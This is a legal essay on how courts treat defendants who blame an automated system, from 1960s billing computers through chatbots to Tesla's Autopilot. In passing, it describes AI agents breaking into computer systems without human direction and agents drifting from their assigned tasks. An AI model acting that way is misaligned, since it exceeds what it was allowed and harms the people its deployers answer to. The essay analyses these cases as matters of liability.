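# How courts have treated the defense that the automated system did it

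## What the defense claims, and the legal terms needed to judge it

The automation defense is the claim that an automated system, not the person or firm being sued, caused the harm. In a well-known example, Moffatt v. Air Canada, the airline told a Canadian tribunal that it was not liable for wrong advice about fares that a passenger had received from its website's chatbot. Defendants have similarly blamed billing computers, autopilots and trading programs, some of them decades before chatbots existed. The defense has become a more pressing issue with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little human direction.

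Most of these disputes involve two kinds of firm, the developer that built or trained the system and the deployer that put it to use in its own business or work, as Air Canada did with its chatbot. Either may blame the system, and they can mean quite different things by it. A court that rejects one version of the defense has not necessarily rejected the others, so each of the five versions needs a name.

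1. The separate-actor claim is that the system is an actor in its own right and answers for its own conduct. An airline tells a customer that the chatbot, and not the airline, gave the wrong answer.
2. The no-knowledge claim is that nobody at the firm intended the harm or knew of it. A landlord whose pricing software kept rents in step with those of rival landlords replies that no one on its staff agreed to fix prices.
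3. The no-act claim is that the firm did nothing, because the process ran by itself. A storage company whose servers copied a film at a customer's command replies that the company copied nothing.
4. The unforeseeable-malfunction claim is that the firm took care and no reasonable person would have expected the failure. A maker of driving software replies that no sensible test would have exposed the fault behind a crash.
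5. The someone-else claim is that another person did it, usually the user or the vendor. An employer blames the company that sold it a program for screening job applicants, and that company replies that the employer chose the settings.

The claim that someone else is responsible can involve several parties. In *AI Liability in Europe*, Botero Arcila (2023) asks who should pay when hiring software discriminates against an applicant: the developer, the company that bought the software, or the employee who was supposed to supervise it.

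### Care, foreseeability and cause

The main obstacle to the separate-actor claim is that nobody can sue a piece of software, so a court that accepted the claim would leave the injured person with no one to sue. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) compares the software's position to that of an animal, whose victim sues the owner. But the lack of anyone else to pay does not by itself make the firm liable. The claimant (the person suing) still has to bring the firm's conduct under some rule of liability, and normally has the burden of proof, which means persuading the court that each element of the rule is more likely true than not.

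Many claims over accidental harm rest on negligence, liability for failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), by California Legislature staff, describes a hypothetical company that makes navigation software for self-driving vehicles. To save money, the company skips recommended safety checks and does not test how the software handles construction zones. A vehicle reaches an unmarked road closure, accelerates when it should stop, and injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian must prove that the company owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused the injury, and that the injury brought losses such as medical bills.

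Pointing out that the software "decided" to accelerate does little to help XYZ, because the pedestrian's complaint is about testing that people at XYZ didn't do. Showing that they meant no harm doesn't help at all. The no-knowledge claim is therefore no defense to negligence, and the no-act claim usually isn't either, since releasing the software was an act. The unforeseeable-malfunction claim is available as a defense because the test for negligence includes care and foreseeability.

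Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person would have expected harm of that kind, but there is disagreement over how a system's autonomy affects foreseeability. In an earlier article, *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), Mukherjee and Chang write that liability for AI now depends on how far the user controlled the output and how far the developer could foresee the harm. A system that learns and adapts may do something that the developer could not foresee and the user could not control. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap". The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under a senior judge, took nearly the opposite view in a July 2026 statement on English law. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce concluded that the more a system can do without human input, the more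 likely its developer is to be liable for what it does.

These views differ largely because they describe the harm more or less broadly. No one at XYZ could have predicted that the software would misread that particular road closure, but anyone could have predicted that vehicles would meet closures and that untested software might handle them badly. The taskforce makes an exception only where "acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", and the broader the kind, the harder the exception is to use. A developer that advertises its product's ability to work out how to do a task will also have trouble arguing that it could not foresee an unexpected method. What counts as foreseeable also changes over time. Legal experts told the Independent Tribune for *When AI goes rogue* that break-ins by AI agents may become easier to call foreseeable as more of them occur.

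Causation usually has two parts. The first is "but for" causation, which means that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. The second is legal cause, also called proximate cause, which limits liability to harms closely enough connected with that conduct. An independent event, or intervening cause, can break that connection, and defendants can use this rule to revive the separate-actor claim. They accept that a machine cannot be sued but argue that its choice was an intervening cause, just as a criminal's choice to stab someone usually relieves the knife's maker of liability. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce accepted that an AI system's autonomous acts resemble human decisions, but worried that this might leave nobody responsible. It concluded that developers or deployers would very probably be liable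 for such acts unless they were unforeseeable. So in English law the intervening-cause argument seems to depend on whether the AI system's act was foreseeable.

The burden of proof can still help the firm, because if nobody can reconstruct why a system acted as it did, the claimant may be unable to show that better testing would have prevented the harm. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that English courts sometimes relax the "but for" test where several parties in breach of duty each contributed to one harm, and that the taskforce saw no reason in principle why they could not do so with AI.

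### Liability without fault

Strict liability is liability for a harm whether or not the defendant took care. It makes the no-knowledge claim irrelevant, along with the half of the unforeseeable-malfunction claim that consists of evidence about testing and precautions. Foreseeability still matters in both of the American forms that *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes. Under the rule on abnormally dangerous activities, a person who does something unusual and highly risky is liable for the foreseeable harms. Under product liability, commercial sellers are liable for injuries from the foreseeable uses of a defective product, whether the defect is in the design, the manufacture or the accompanying information.

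Deciding whether a product is "defective" also brings back some of the argument about care. American courts hearing a design-defect claim will probably ask whether a safer alternative design was feasible, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, and a developer can answer that none was. Another question is whether software is a product at all. In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 currently covers AI only where it forms part of a physical thing such as a robot, according to Whittaker, one of the taskforce's expert advisers, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* A person injured by a robot there may not need to prove carelessness, but a person who suffers loss from a chatbot probably does, unless a contract or some other duty covers the loss.

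Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong that someone else did while acting for you. The standard case is an employer who pays for an employee's carelessness at work. *Insuring emerging risks* raises the possibility of extending this to AI agents. If courts did so, a firm that won the separate-actor claim by persuading a judge to treat its system as a kind of employee would owe damages for the system's wrongs. Its only defense would be the exception lawyers call frolic and detour, under which employers are not liable for an employee who goes off on his own business. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) treats an AI agent that drifts away from its assigned task as the nearest equivalent, but also places such drift under strict product liability, so the exception might free the deployer and leave the developer to pay.

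The English taskforce rejected the extension, reasoning that a firm can be vicariously liable only for a person who is also liable, and an AI system is not a person. A firm can still be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses AI. It may also owe a non-delegable duty, which it cannot discharge by handing the work to others, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. The hospital is likely to be liable even if it chose and used the AI tool carefully, and it cannot avoid liability by blaming the company that built the tool. This is one of the few rules that completely bar the someone-else claim, at least against the patient.

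American lawyers also use the law of agency, under which a principal is responsible for what a legal agent does with the principal's authority. A legal agent is a person or firm that has agreed to act on the principal's behalf, which is different from an "AI agent". Frankfurt Kurnit thinks courts will probably ask whether the deployer authorized the conduct or led outsiders to believe that it had.

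### Intent, knowledge and the defendant's own act

The no-knowledge claim is strongest under a state-of-mind requirement, a rule that makes a defendant liable only if it intended the harm, knew of it or was reckless. Deceit has such a requirement. According to the taskforce, a chatbot's false statement amounts to deceit only if the developer or user intended the false output or was reckless about its truth, and also intended someone to believe it. The same statement might support a negligence claim without any evidence of intent, so the rule the claimant sues under can decide whether the defense works. The main American anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also requires intent. By August 2026, several law firms had pointed out that no court had yet considered how to establish intent when a program breaks into a computer system without a human directing it.

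Corporations don't have minds, so judges have long inferred their intent from conduct and attributed to them what their staff knew and wanted. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) takes this point from a white paper by the law professor Daniel Gervais and John Nay of Stanford. A firm that kept a system running through months of complaints would have a weak claim that it didn't know of the problem, even if no employee was involved in the particular transaction.

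The no-act claim has a narrower basis in US copyright law. Several courts require volitional conduct, meaning that the defendant's own act, and not merely its automatic system, made the copy. Few other rules contain this requirement. Mukherjee and Chang cite Religious Technology Center v. Netcom, a 1995 case about an internet access provider, and worry that a user who gives an AI agent a general instruction could rely on the volitional conduct requirement when the agent copies protected material.

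### Dividing the blame

Comparative fault divides responsibility for a harm among several parties by percentage. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, illustrate it with a $100,000 injury for which the victim is 1% at fault, one defendant 1% and another defendant 98%. The victim's own share reduces the award to $99,000. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own percentage, so the 1% defendant pays $1,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the whole $99,000 from the 1% defendant, perhaps because only that defendant has money.

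The claim that someone else is at fault helps a deployer much more under several liability, where each percentage point of fault shifted to its vendor reduces what the deployer owes. Under joint and several liability, the deployer still owes the victim the full sum and has to pursue the vendor for a share. Firms often agree by contract in advance how to split the damages, but those terms do not bind the injured person. Some American states also keep an older rule, contributory negligence, under which a victim who is even slightly at fault recovers nothing. In English law, the same term means a partial defense that can only reduce the damages.

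Jurors cannot assign a percentage of fault to the AI system, but blaming it may still help the deployer. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in written cases of harm involving generative AI, and about 36% assigned some fault to the system. The experimenters then told everyone that the system could not bear fault and asked them to divide the blame again. In between 27% and 73% of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, some of that blame went to the victim or the user rather than all of it to the deployer. The range is wide because the result depends on how one counts, and the participants were answering an online survey, without hearing lawyers or deliberating as a real jury would. Still, the study suggests that claiming the AI is a separate actor could reduce the damages a deployer pays by influencing jurors, even though the claim has no legal standing.

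### Denying the claim and raising a defense

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of defense. A defendant may deny an element of the claim, in which case it has nothing to prove and wins if the claimant's evidence falls short. The other kind, an affirmative defense, is a reason to escape liability that the defendant must raise and prove. LSD.Law's *Affirmative defense* paraphrases it as "Yes, I did X, but here's why I shouldn't be held responsible".

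The burden of proof matters most when nobody can find out what happened inside the system. Suppose the evidence is evenly balanced on whether anyone could have foreseen a malfunction. If foreseeability is an element of the claim, as it is in negligence, the firm wins. If the firm had to prove unforeseeability as an affirmative defense, it would lose on the same evidence.

The unforeseeable-malfunction claim is usually a denial, and so are the no-knowledge and no-act claims wherever the rule requires knowledge or an act. The someone-else claim can be a denial or an affirmative defense. A defendant who says "we did not cause this" is making a denial, but an American defendant who wants a percentage of the fault assigned to the victim ordinarily has to plead and prove the victim's fault. Only the separate-actor claim, in which the defendant admits that its system did it but argues that the system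 is responsible, looks entirely like an affirmative defense. A statute that bars only this defense, such as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, can therefore leave most of the denials in place.

### The limits of the case record

Few rulings address the automation defense by name, and most firms do not plead it explicitly. When California's legislators considered the bill that became section 1714.46, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *AB 316* (2025), called the defense "theoretical" and had not seen it used in the state. Legislative staff wrote that defendants had instead relied on free speech, the federal law that shields online services from liability for their users' posts, or the claimant's failure to prove an element. The same staff paper describes the defense both as something that courts weigh case by case and as untested, and it cites no case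 in which a court weighed it. These papers date from 2025 and address the separate-actor claim. A search for that claim would have missed ordinary denials of foreseeability, which may serve the same purpose.

Judges also restate arguments in their own words. The best-known sentence in *Moffatt*, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", is the tribunal's summary of Air Canada's position and begins with "In effect". The Office of Senate Floor Analyses, in *AB 316* (2025), reprinted a news story that attributed the phrase to the airline. Readers who rely on such reports will think that firms make the boldest version of the claim more often than they do.

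Many disputes settle without a ruling, and those with the worst facts for the defendant may be the most likely to settle. Some of the existing rulings carry little authority. Moffatt was a dispute over less than $2,000 before a body that *Air Canada's Chatbot case* (Bridges, 2024) likens to a small claims court, and it does not bind American judges. In other cases the only decision is a preliminary one. A judge who refuses to dismiss a lawsuit at the outset assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether they would add up to a valid claim. In 2025 the court in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a suit over the death of a 14-year-old who had used a chatbot, let several claims proceed on this basis without deciding whether they were right. The taskforce's statement on English law is more complete than any of these rulings, but it is not binding either, and the taskforce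 had very few decided AI cases to draw on.

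## Billing and account errors blamed on computers

By 1972 two American appeals courts had rejected the excuse that a computer caused an error in a customer's account. The programs in those cases did simple clerical work, such as recording payments and issuing notices, so the judges could easily trace each error to something a person had done or failed to do.

### A repossessed car and a revived insurance policy

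In Ford Motor Credit v. Swarens, the lender repossessed Swarens's car although he had made his payments and shown its collectors his canceled checks. In court, the company blamed a computer error. In 1969 the Kentucky Court of Appeals, then the state's highest court, upheld a judgment for Swarens. The judges reasoned that people enter a computer's data and interpret its output, and that relying on the computer did not excuse a company that had had repeated and obvious chances to find its mistake.

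The company would probably have lost even without those chances. American law generally treats taking someone else's property as wrongful even when the taker honestly believes it has a right to it, so trusting the computer's records in good faith would not have helped. The canceled checks made the company's conduct look much worse, because its staff went ahead after seeing proof that the records were wrong.

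They also gave Swarens evidence from outside the lender's own system, which many customers lack. Peritz (1986), in *Computer Data and Reliability*, cites the case as an example of an erroneous credit statement and argues that American judges trusted computer records too readily. Federal courts admitted printouts as ordinary business records, and the person who objected, often an individual facing a large firm or a government agency, then had to persuade the judge or jury that they were unreliable. Peritz thought the firm should first have to show that its system worked properly, since its own staff knew the hardware and programs. An outsider might find it too expensive to examine the system, and someone could change the data or the program without leaving a trace.

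A firm uses the automation defense only after accepting that its computer was wrong. If a customer cannot prove the mistake, the firm relies on the computer's record instead. Michigan's unemployment agency later did the same on a much larger scale, when its software wrongly accused people of benefit fraud.

The computer excuse had a stronger legal basis in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* than in Swarens, because the rule in dispute required both knowledge and intent. Murrah (1972) wrote the opinion for the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Bockhorst, who lived in Kansas, had let his car insurance lapse in August 1969 by not paying the premium. At about 12:45 a.m. on Saturday, October 4, he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he mailed a check for six months' premium to State Farm's local representative, Dame, then went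 to see him and told him about the accident. Dame picked up the check at about 1 p.m. and forwarded it to the regional office without mentioning the accident or when he had received the payment.

On Monday Dame told the company's claims adjuster, who telephoned the claims superintendent, and the superintendent warned the division that processed payments. According to trial testimony, that division learned of the accident only after the payment had gone into the computer and could not be removed. The computer, which had no data about the accident, automatically issued a notice reinstating the policy from 12:01 a.m. on October 4, 44 minutes before the accident. State Farm mailed the notice on October 10. It did not tell Bockhorst until November 18 that his coverage could not have begun before 1 p.m. on the day of the accident.

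State Farm asked the courts to declare that it owed nothing. It argued in part that a policy is void if the customer already knows of the loss when he pays. Murrah replied that the precedents for this rule involved customers who had hidden the loss, whereas Bockhorst had reported his, and that an insurer may choose to cover a loss it knows about. The remaining question was whether State Farm had made that choice. Under Kansas law, a party waived a right only if it knew all the facts and gave up the right intentionally. State Farm said that it had not met either condition, since the people processing the payment did not know about the accident and the reinstatement was the unavoidable product of a computer.

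The court rejected both points. On knowledge, it held that a company cannot rely on one department's ignorance of what another department knows, and several State Farm employees knew the facts by October 6, four days before the notice went out. On intent, the court found that State Farm could have avoided the reinstatement. The company conceded that if Dame had mentioned the accident, the payment would never have gone into the computer, and that if he had written down the time, the policy would have started at that time. Murrah wrote, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." State Farm had to cover the accident.

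The finding on intent is harder to accept than the finding on knowledge. Nobody at State Farm wanted to insure an accident that had already happened, and both the adjuster and the claims superintendent doubted that Bockhorst was covered. The court inferred intent by combining what those two knew with what the computer did. A judge who required one person to have both known the facts and decided to reinstate the policy could have ruled for State Farm. But the delay counted heavily against the company. For six weeks after October 6, nobody told Bockhorst definitely that he had no cover, though somebody could have written to him even if nobody could remove the payment from the computer.

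Murrah also wrote that a computer operates only on the information and directions its programmers supply. That was a fair description of insurance software in 1969. A defendant whose system learned its behavior from data could argue that the description no longer fits, because no programmer gave the direction that caused the harm. That argument would not undermine the rest of the opinion, because State Farm's employees knew about the problem and had time to correct it, and neither fact depends on how the program worked.

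### The duty to correct a known error: Kane v. Healthfirst

Some statutes make it unlawful to leave an error uncorrected, even if the error was innocent. In *Kane v. Healthfirst, Inc. et al* (Ramos, 2015), a federal trial judge in New York applied such a statute to hospitals that had sent wrong bills to Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. New York State paid Healthfirst, a nonprofit insurer, a monthly amount to cover Medicaid patients. Hospitals in Healthfirst's network agreed to accept its payments as payment in full, apart from small charges to some patients. Healthfirst sent the hospitals electronic payment statements with codes showing whether they could bill anyone else for the same treatment.

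In 2009, errors began to occur when codes from Healthfirst's software were converted into the codes used by the hospitals' software. The converted codes wrongly indicated that the hospitals could seek more money, so the hospitals' billing programs generated bills to Medicaid and sent them automatically. The state paid many of them.

State auditors told Continuum Health Partners, which ran the hospitals, about the problem in September 2010. The software vendor supplied a correction that December, which stopped new errors but left the old overpayments in the hospitals' accounts. Continuum asked an employee, Robert Kane, to find out which claims the fault had affected. On February 4, 2011, Kane emailed several managers a spreadsheet of more than 900 suspect claims worth over $1 million, and said that the list needed further analysis. About half of the claims were not overpayments, but the list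 included most of the actual overpayments.

Continuum fired Kane four days later. According to the government's complaint, Continuum did nothing more with the spreadsheet and never showed it to the auditors, who kept finding batches of wrong claims on their own until February 2012. Continuum repaid five claims in February 2011 and the rest in stages, finishing in March 2013. It repaid more than 300 of them only after federal investigators sent a formal demand for information in June 2012.

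Kane sued in April 2011 under the False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government that lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. In 2014 the United States and New York State took over the claims against Continuum and two of its hospitals. They did not take up the case against Healthfirst or allege that sending the wrong bills was itself a violation. The False Claims Act applies only to people who act "knowingly", which covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, but not innocent mistakes or ordinary carelessness. The hospitals therefore had a good argument that they had not knowingly sent false bills, since their programs had sent the bills automatically on the basis of faulty codes.

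The governments' case was about what happened to the money afterwards, and it depended on three rules. The False Claims Act makes a person liable for knowingly avoiding an obligation to pay money to the government. Congress amended the Act in 2009 so that keeping an overpayment could count as such an obligation. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires anyone who receives a Medicare or Medicaid overpayment to report and return it within 60 days of the date it was "identified". Money kept beyond that deadline becomes an obligation under the False Claims Act. The United States asked for three times its losses plus $11,000 for each overpayment that the hospitals had improperly kept.

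Congress had not defined "identified", and no court had yet interpreted it. The hospitals said that it meant classified with certainty, and that Kane's rough list therefore did not start the 60 days. The government said notice of a likely overpayment was enough. Ramos found that dictionaries supported either reading. The hospitals' best argument came from the law's drafting. An earlier House bill had set the deadline for "known" overpayments and defined the word to include recklessness and deliberate ignorance, but Congress enacted the Senate's text, which said "identified". The hospitals inferred that Congress wanted a stricter test. Ramos agreed that the change could not be dismissed as insignificant, but nothing in the record explained it, and "identified" could also mean pointed out or recognized.

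Judge Ramos therefore considered the practical effect of each reading. If the 60 days began only when a provider had worked out exactly what it owed, the provider could put off the deadline indefinitely by not doing the work. He called this a "perverse incentive to delay learning the amount due" and held that the period begins when the provider has notice of a potential overpayment, as Continuum did when it received Kane's spreadsheet.

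The hospitals objected that 60 days was often too short. After an audit raised doubts about some bills, a provider might have to retrieve medical records, consult the treating doctors, coding staff and perhaps lawyers, and then extend the audit to other periods. Ramos accepted that the rule could be very demanding and that the statute gave no extra time to a provider doing its best. But he answered that missing the deadline creates an obligation, and that a provider breaks the law only if it also knowingly avoids that obligation. A hospital still working through its spreadsheets on day 61 would not be acting with reckless disregard or deliberate ignorance. This answer is reasonable, but a slow and honest hospital must still rely on a judge's view of its diligence and on the restraint of prosecutors, who had said in court that they would not bring such a case.

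Continuum's lawyers suggested that it might have been waiting for the fuller analysis that Kane had said was necessary. Judge Ramos found this implausible, since Continuum had fired the author of the report and identified nobody who had taken over the work. The lawyers also argued that "avoiding" an obligation requires an active step. Ramos disagreed, reasoning that a person who has notice of a problem and a legal duty to deal with it avoids that duty by doing nothing. On August 3, 2015, he refused to dismiss the case. The ruling was preliminary, and he noted that the hospitals could still produce evidence that they had investigated.

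In August 2016 the hospitals and Continuum settled for $2.95 million instead of going to trial. HHS-OIG's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces $2.95 Million Settlement With Hospital Group* (2016) describes their conduct as willfully delaying repayment of more than $800,000. Stempel (2016), reporting for Reuters, put the overpayments at more than $844,000 on 444 claims. The hospitals had already returned that money, so they paid the entire settlement, about three and a half times the overpayments, for returning it late. A trial could have cost them more, since the federal penalties alone might have approached $4.9 million at $11,000 for each of the 444 claims.

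According to the National Law Review, Continuum admitted as part of the settlement that a software compatibility issue had caused it to submit the wrong claims by mistake from 2009 onward, and that others had brought the errors to its attention in late 2010 and early 2011. Continuum could admit the software fault without admitting fraud because the governments were not suing over the fault. It would have gained little by blaming Healthfirst or the vendor, since neither of them was holding the money.

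Kane is a trial judge's reading of one statute, and few other industries have a fixed period for correcting mistakes. In other cases, claimants must rely on more general rules, such as the rule in Bockhorst that treats employees' knowledge as the company's. Under either approach, a firm can truthfully say that it did not know of its software's error until somebody reports it, and from then on the question is what its staff did about the report. Firms might respond by discouraging reports, but the False Claims Act partly addresses this by including deliberate ignorance in its definition of knowledge.

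### Lokken v. UnitedHealth: the insurer says that people decided

In Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth, the defendant argues the reverse of the automation defense, that its program did not make the decisions. The families of deceased patients sued the insurer in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The patients had belonged to its Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that provide federal health insurance, mainly to people over 65. The families allege that UnitedHealth cut off payment for care that the patients' own doctors considered necessary, using nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. UnitedHealth says that the estimates help staff and families plan a patient's care, and that physicians decide on coverage under Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

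UnitedHealth's plan documents told members that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the families' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith that comes with a contract. He reasoned that a court could decide these by comparing what the insurer did with what its documents promised. UnitedHealth therefore has a good reason not to blame the software, since saying that it made the decisions would mean admitting what the families say broke the contract.

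The remaining dispute is largely about how the physicians worked. A physician who signed every denial may still have done little more than approve the program's estimate, and the families' case would be stronger if staff had been under pressure to follow those estimates. Judge Tunheim's ruling, like Ramos's, was preliminary and so did not settle this. Most of the evidence is in UnitedHealth's records, so the families depend on discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can require the other to hand over documents.

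## Autopilot: from a 1949 air collision to Benavides v. Tesla

In the billing cases, nobody was watching the computer when it made its mistake, but an autopilot works beside a person at the controls who can usually take over. After a crash, the operator argues that the autopilot was in control, and the manufacturer argues that the operator was. Courts have held operators responsible since at least 1949, but no jury found Tesla liable for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system until 2025.

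### Operators who trusted the machine

On July 18, 1947, an Army "Black Widow" fighter flying at 220 miles per hour over Wauseon, Ohio, collided with a small Aeronca Cub. The collision killed both people in the Cub, its pilot, Walter Hyde Jr., 23, and Joanne Kyle, 18. The fighter was on autopilot, which the court called "robot control." Its pilot testified that he had looked in every direction at 15-second intervals and never saw the Cub. He did not know he had hit another plane until he got back to his base.

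Freed (1949), in *Brouse v. United States*, found that the Army pilot had failed to keep a proper lookout and awarded a total of $19,882.50 against the government. Nobody blamed the autopilot, which had held its course. But Freed wrote that the obligation to keep a constant lookout from a plane under robot control was "unavoidable", and more plainly so on a recognized airway. He did not say how often a pilot must look, but by this pilot's own account, his plane covered nearly a mile between looks.

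Drivers have also blamed cruise control for speeding. A New Jersey state trooper caught Milton Packin doing 69 miles per hour in a 50 zone. Packin testified that a mechanic had repaired the cruise control that morning, that he had set it at 50, and that he had not looked at the speedometer again until the car "took off". He argued that he was not "driving", because the device controlled the speed, and that he had not intended to speed. Labrecque (1969), in *State v. Packin*, rejected both the no-act and the no-knowledge claim. A motorist who "entrusts his car to the control of an automatic device" is still driving it, and New Jersey did not require proof of intent for speeding. Packin could also have switched the device off by touching the brake.

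Kansas police stopped Keith Baker for driving 77 miles per hour in a 55 zone. He offered evidence that his cruise control had stuck in the "accelerate" position, and that he had pressed the off button, pressed the coast button and tapped the brakes without immediate success. Baker accepted that speeding required no criminal intent in Kansas, but he argued that the state still had to show a voluntary act. The trial judge refused to admit the evidence and fined him $10.

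In *State v. Baker* (1977), Spencer upheld the driver's speeding conviction. He agreed that drivers have a defense if their speeding resulted from an unforeseen event that they had not caused and could not prevent, but held that the stuck cruise control did not qualify. He reasoned that brakes and throttles are essential parts of a car, whereas a driver chooses to switch on cruise control and delegate part of the driving to it.

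That distinction is fairly weak. State courts disagreed even about whether the failure of an essential part excuses a driver. Minnesota's Supreme Court excused a driver whose brakes had failed without warning, while Ohio's upheld the conviction of a bus driver in much the same position. In a modern car, software may also operate the brakes and throttle, which makes it harder for a judge to separate an optional device from the essential parts. The better ground for the ruling is that Baker stopped when the police told him to, which suggests that he could have slowed down earlier. Neither speeding offense required proof of fault, so the two cases do not show how a court would treat the same excuse if prosecutors had to prove that the driver was careless.

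### Riad, Vasquez and the "moral crumple zone"

On December 29, 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla Model S left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light at 74 miles per hour and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. The car was using Autopilot, which steers within a lane and controls speed but relies on the driver to watch the road. Los Angeles County prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter, probably the first felony charges in the United States against a driver using a widely sold driver-assistance system. The charging documents did not mention Autopilot. At a preliminary hearing, a Tesla engineer testified that the sensors had detected a hand on the wheel and that nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash. Riad pleaded no contest and received two years' probation in 2023, so no jury considered whether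 Autopilot had misled him.

On the night of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to take over if necessary, was behind the wheel, and a television show was streaming on her phone. Her lawyers said that she was only listening to it, but the police concluded that an attentive operator would have avoided the crash.

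Federal investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board also faulted Uber. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety procedures and supervision as contributing factors.

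In 2019, an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish called this pattern a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many people blamed the control-room staff, although a valve had stuck open and a misleading indicator light had suggested that it was closed.

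Elish's idea applies to operators who had limited control over what happened, so Vasquez is an imperfect example. She could have braked at any time, and watching the road was her whole job, so she deserved some blame. But the idea does explain why only she faced criminal charges, even though Uber had chosen to rely on one person staying alert for hours while a machine did nearly all the driving. People find it easier to blame an inattentive driver than a decision about staffing or software. In experiments, too, participants have blamed the driver more than the car when both made mistakes.

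### The crash on Card Sound Road

In Autopilot cases, Tesla's lawyers have mainly argued that the driver was at fault. That defense succeeded in the first trial over a fatal crash, in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. It was harder to make in Benavides v. Tesla, because the people the car hit had done nothing wrong.

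The parties agreed on many of the facts, which Beth Bloom, the federal trial judge in Miami who heard the case, set out in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo in a Model S with Autopilot on. He was on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit, rural two-lane road where Autopilot limited itself to 45 miles per hour. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62, which overrode the speed control, but the car kept steering itself. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-intersection and struck a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which hit Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, a young couple who had stopped to look at the stars. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

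McGee blamed himself at once, telling the 911 operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking." He later testified that he knew it was his job, not the car's, to notice stop signs, but that he had expected Autopilot to help him avoid collisions and to stop for a parked car.

The plaintiffs, Angulo and the Benavides family, built much of their case on the car's records. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, yet it sounded no alarm and did not brake. In the three months McGee had owned the car, he had also received 23 Autopilot "strikeouts", which disable the system when a driver ignores its warnings to pay attention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and carrying on with Autopilot. He had already had one strikeout on the day of the crash.

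McGee was not a defendant at the trial, since the plaintiffs had sued him separately and settled. Tesla asked Judge Bloom to end the case before trial, arguing that McGee alone was responsible. She dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but sent those of defective design and failure to warn to a jury. Stempel (2025), in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, reported her reasoning that McGee's admission of unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to prevent the collision. Tesla's design and warnings might have caused that mistaken belief.

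### What the jury had to weigh

The plaintiffs said that Tesla should have limited Autopilot to the roads it was designed for (a restriction called geofencing), used a better way to monitor the driver's attention than checking for hands on the wheel, and designed the car to warn McGee or brake for the obstacles it had detected. They also said that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. The owner's manual said that the steering feature was for highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver, but McGee's car let him use it on Card Sound Road.

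Tesla (2025), in a motion filed after the verdict, answered each point:

- Of more than 70 models with driver assistance in 2019, only one, a Cadillac, had geofencing, and that car let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Industry guidance left it to the driver to decide where to use such systems.
- Only four cars then used a camera to check on the driver. McGee's hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds, so a system that checked for hands had no reason to object.
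- No car sold in 2019 would have stopped for the side of a vehicle parked beyond the road, in the dark, at that speed, with the driver's foot on the accelerator. The Model S had recognized the Tahoe only in "shadow mode", which collects data for future features and cannot operate the brakes. Braking for objects outside the lane would also have caused false alarms and perhaps other crashes.

Under Florida law a jury must judge a design by the technical knowledge that existed when the manufacturer built the product, so these comparisons are legally relevant. They are strongest on braking, where one of the plaintiffs' experts, Alan Moore, never firmly concluded that the emergency brake should have engaged. They are weaker on monitoring, because the plaintiffs did not need to identify a better car. Tesla already had a lockout, and McGee's repeated strikeouts showed that he could cancel it in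 moments by shifting into park. A longer lockout would have required no new sensor, and one of the plaintiffs' experts testified that it would have prevented the crash.

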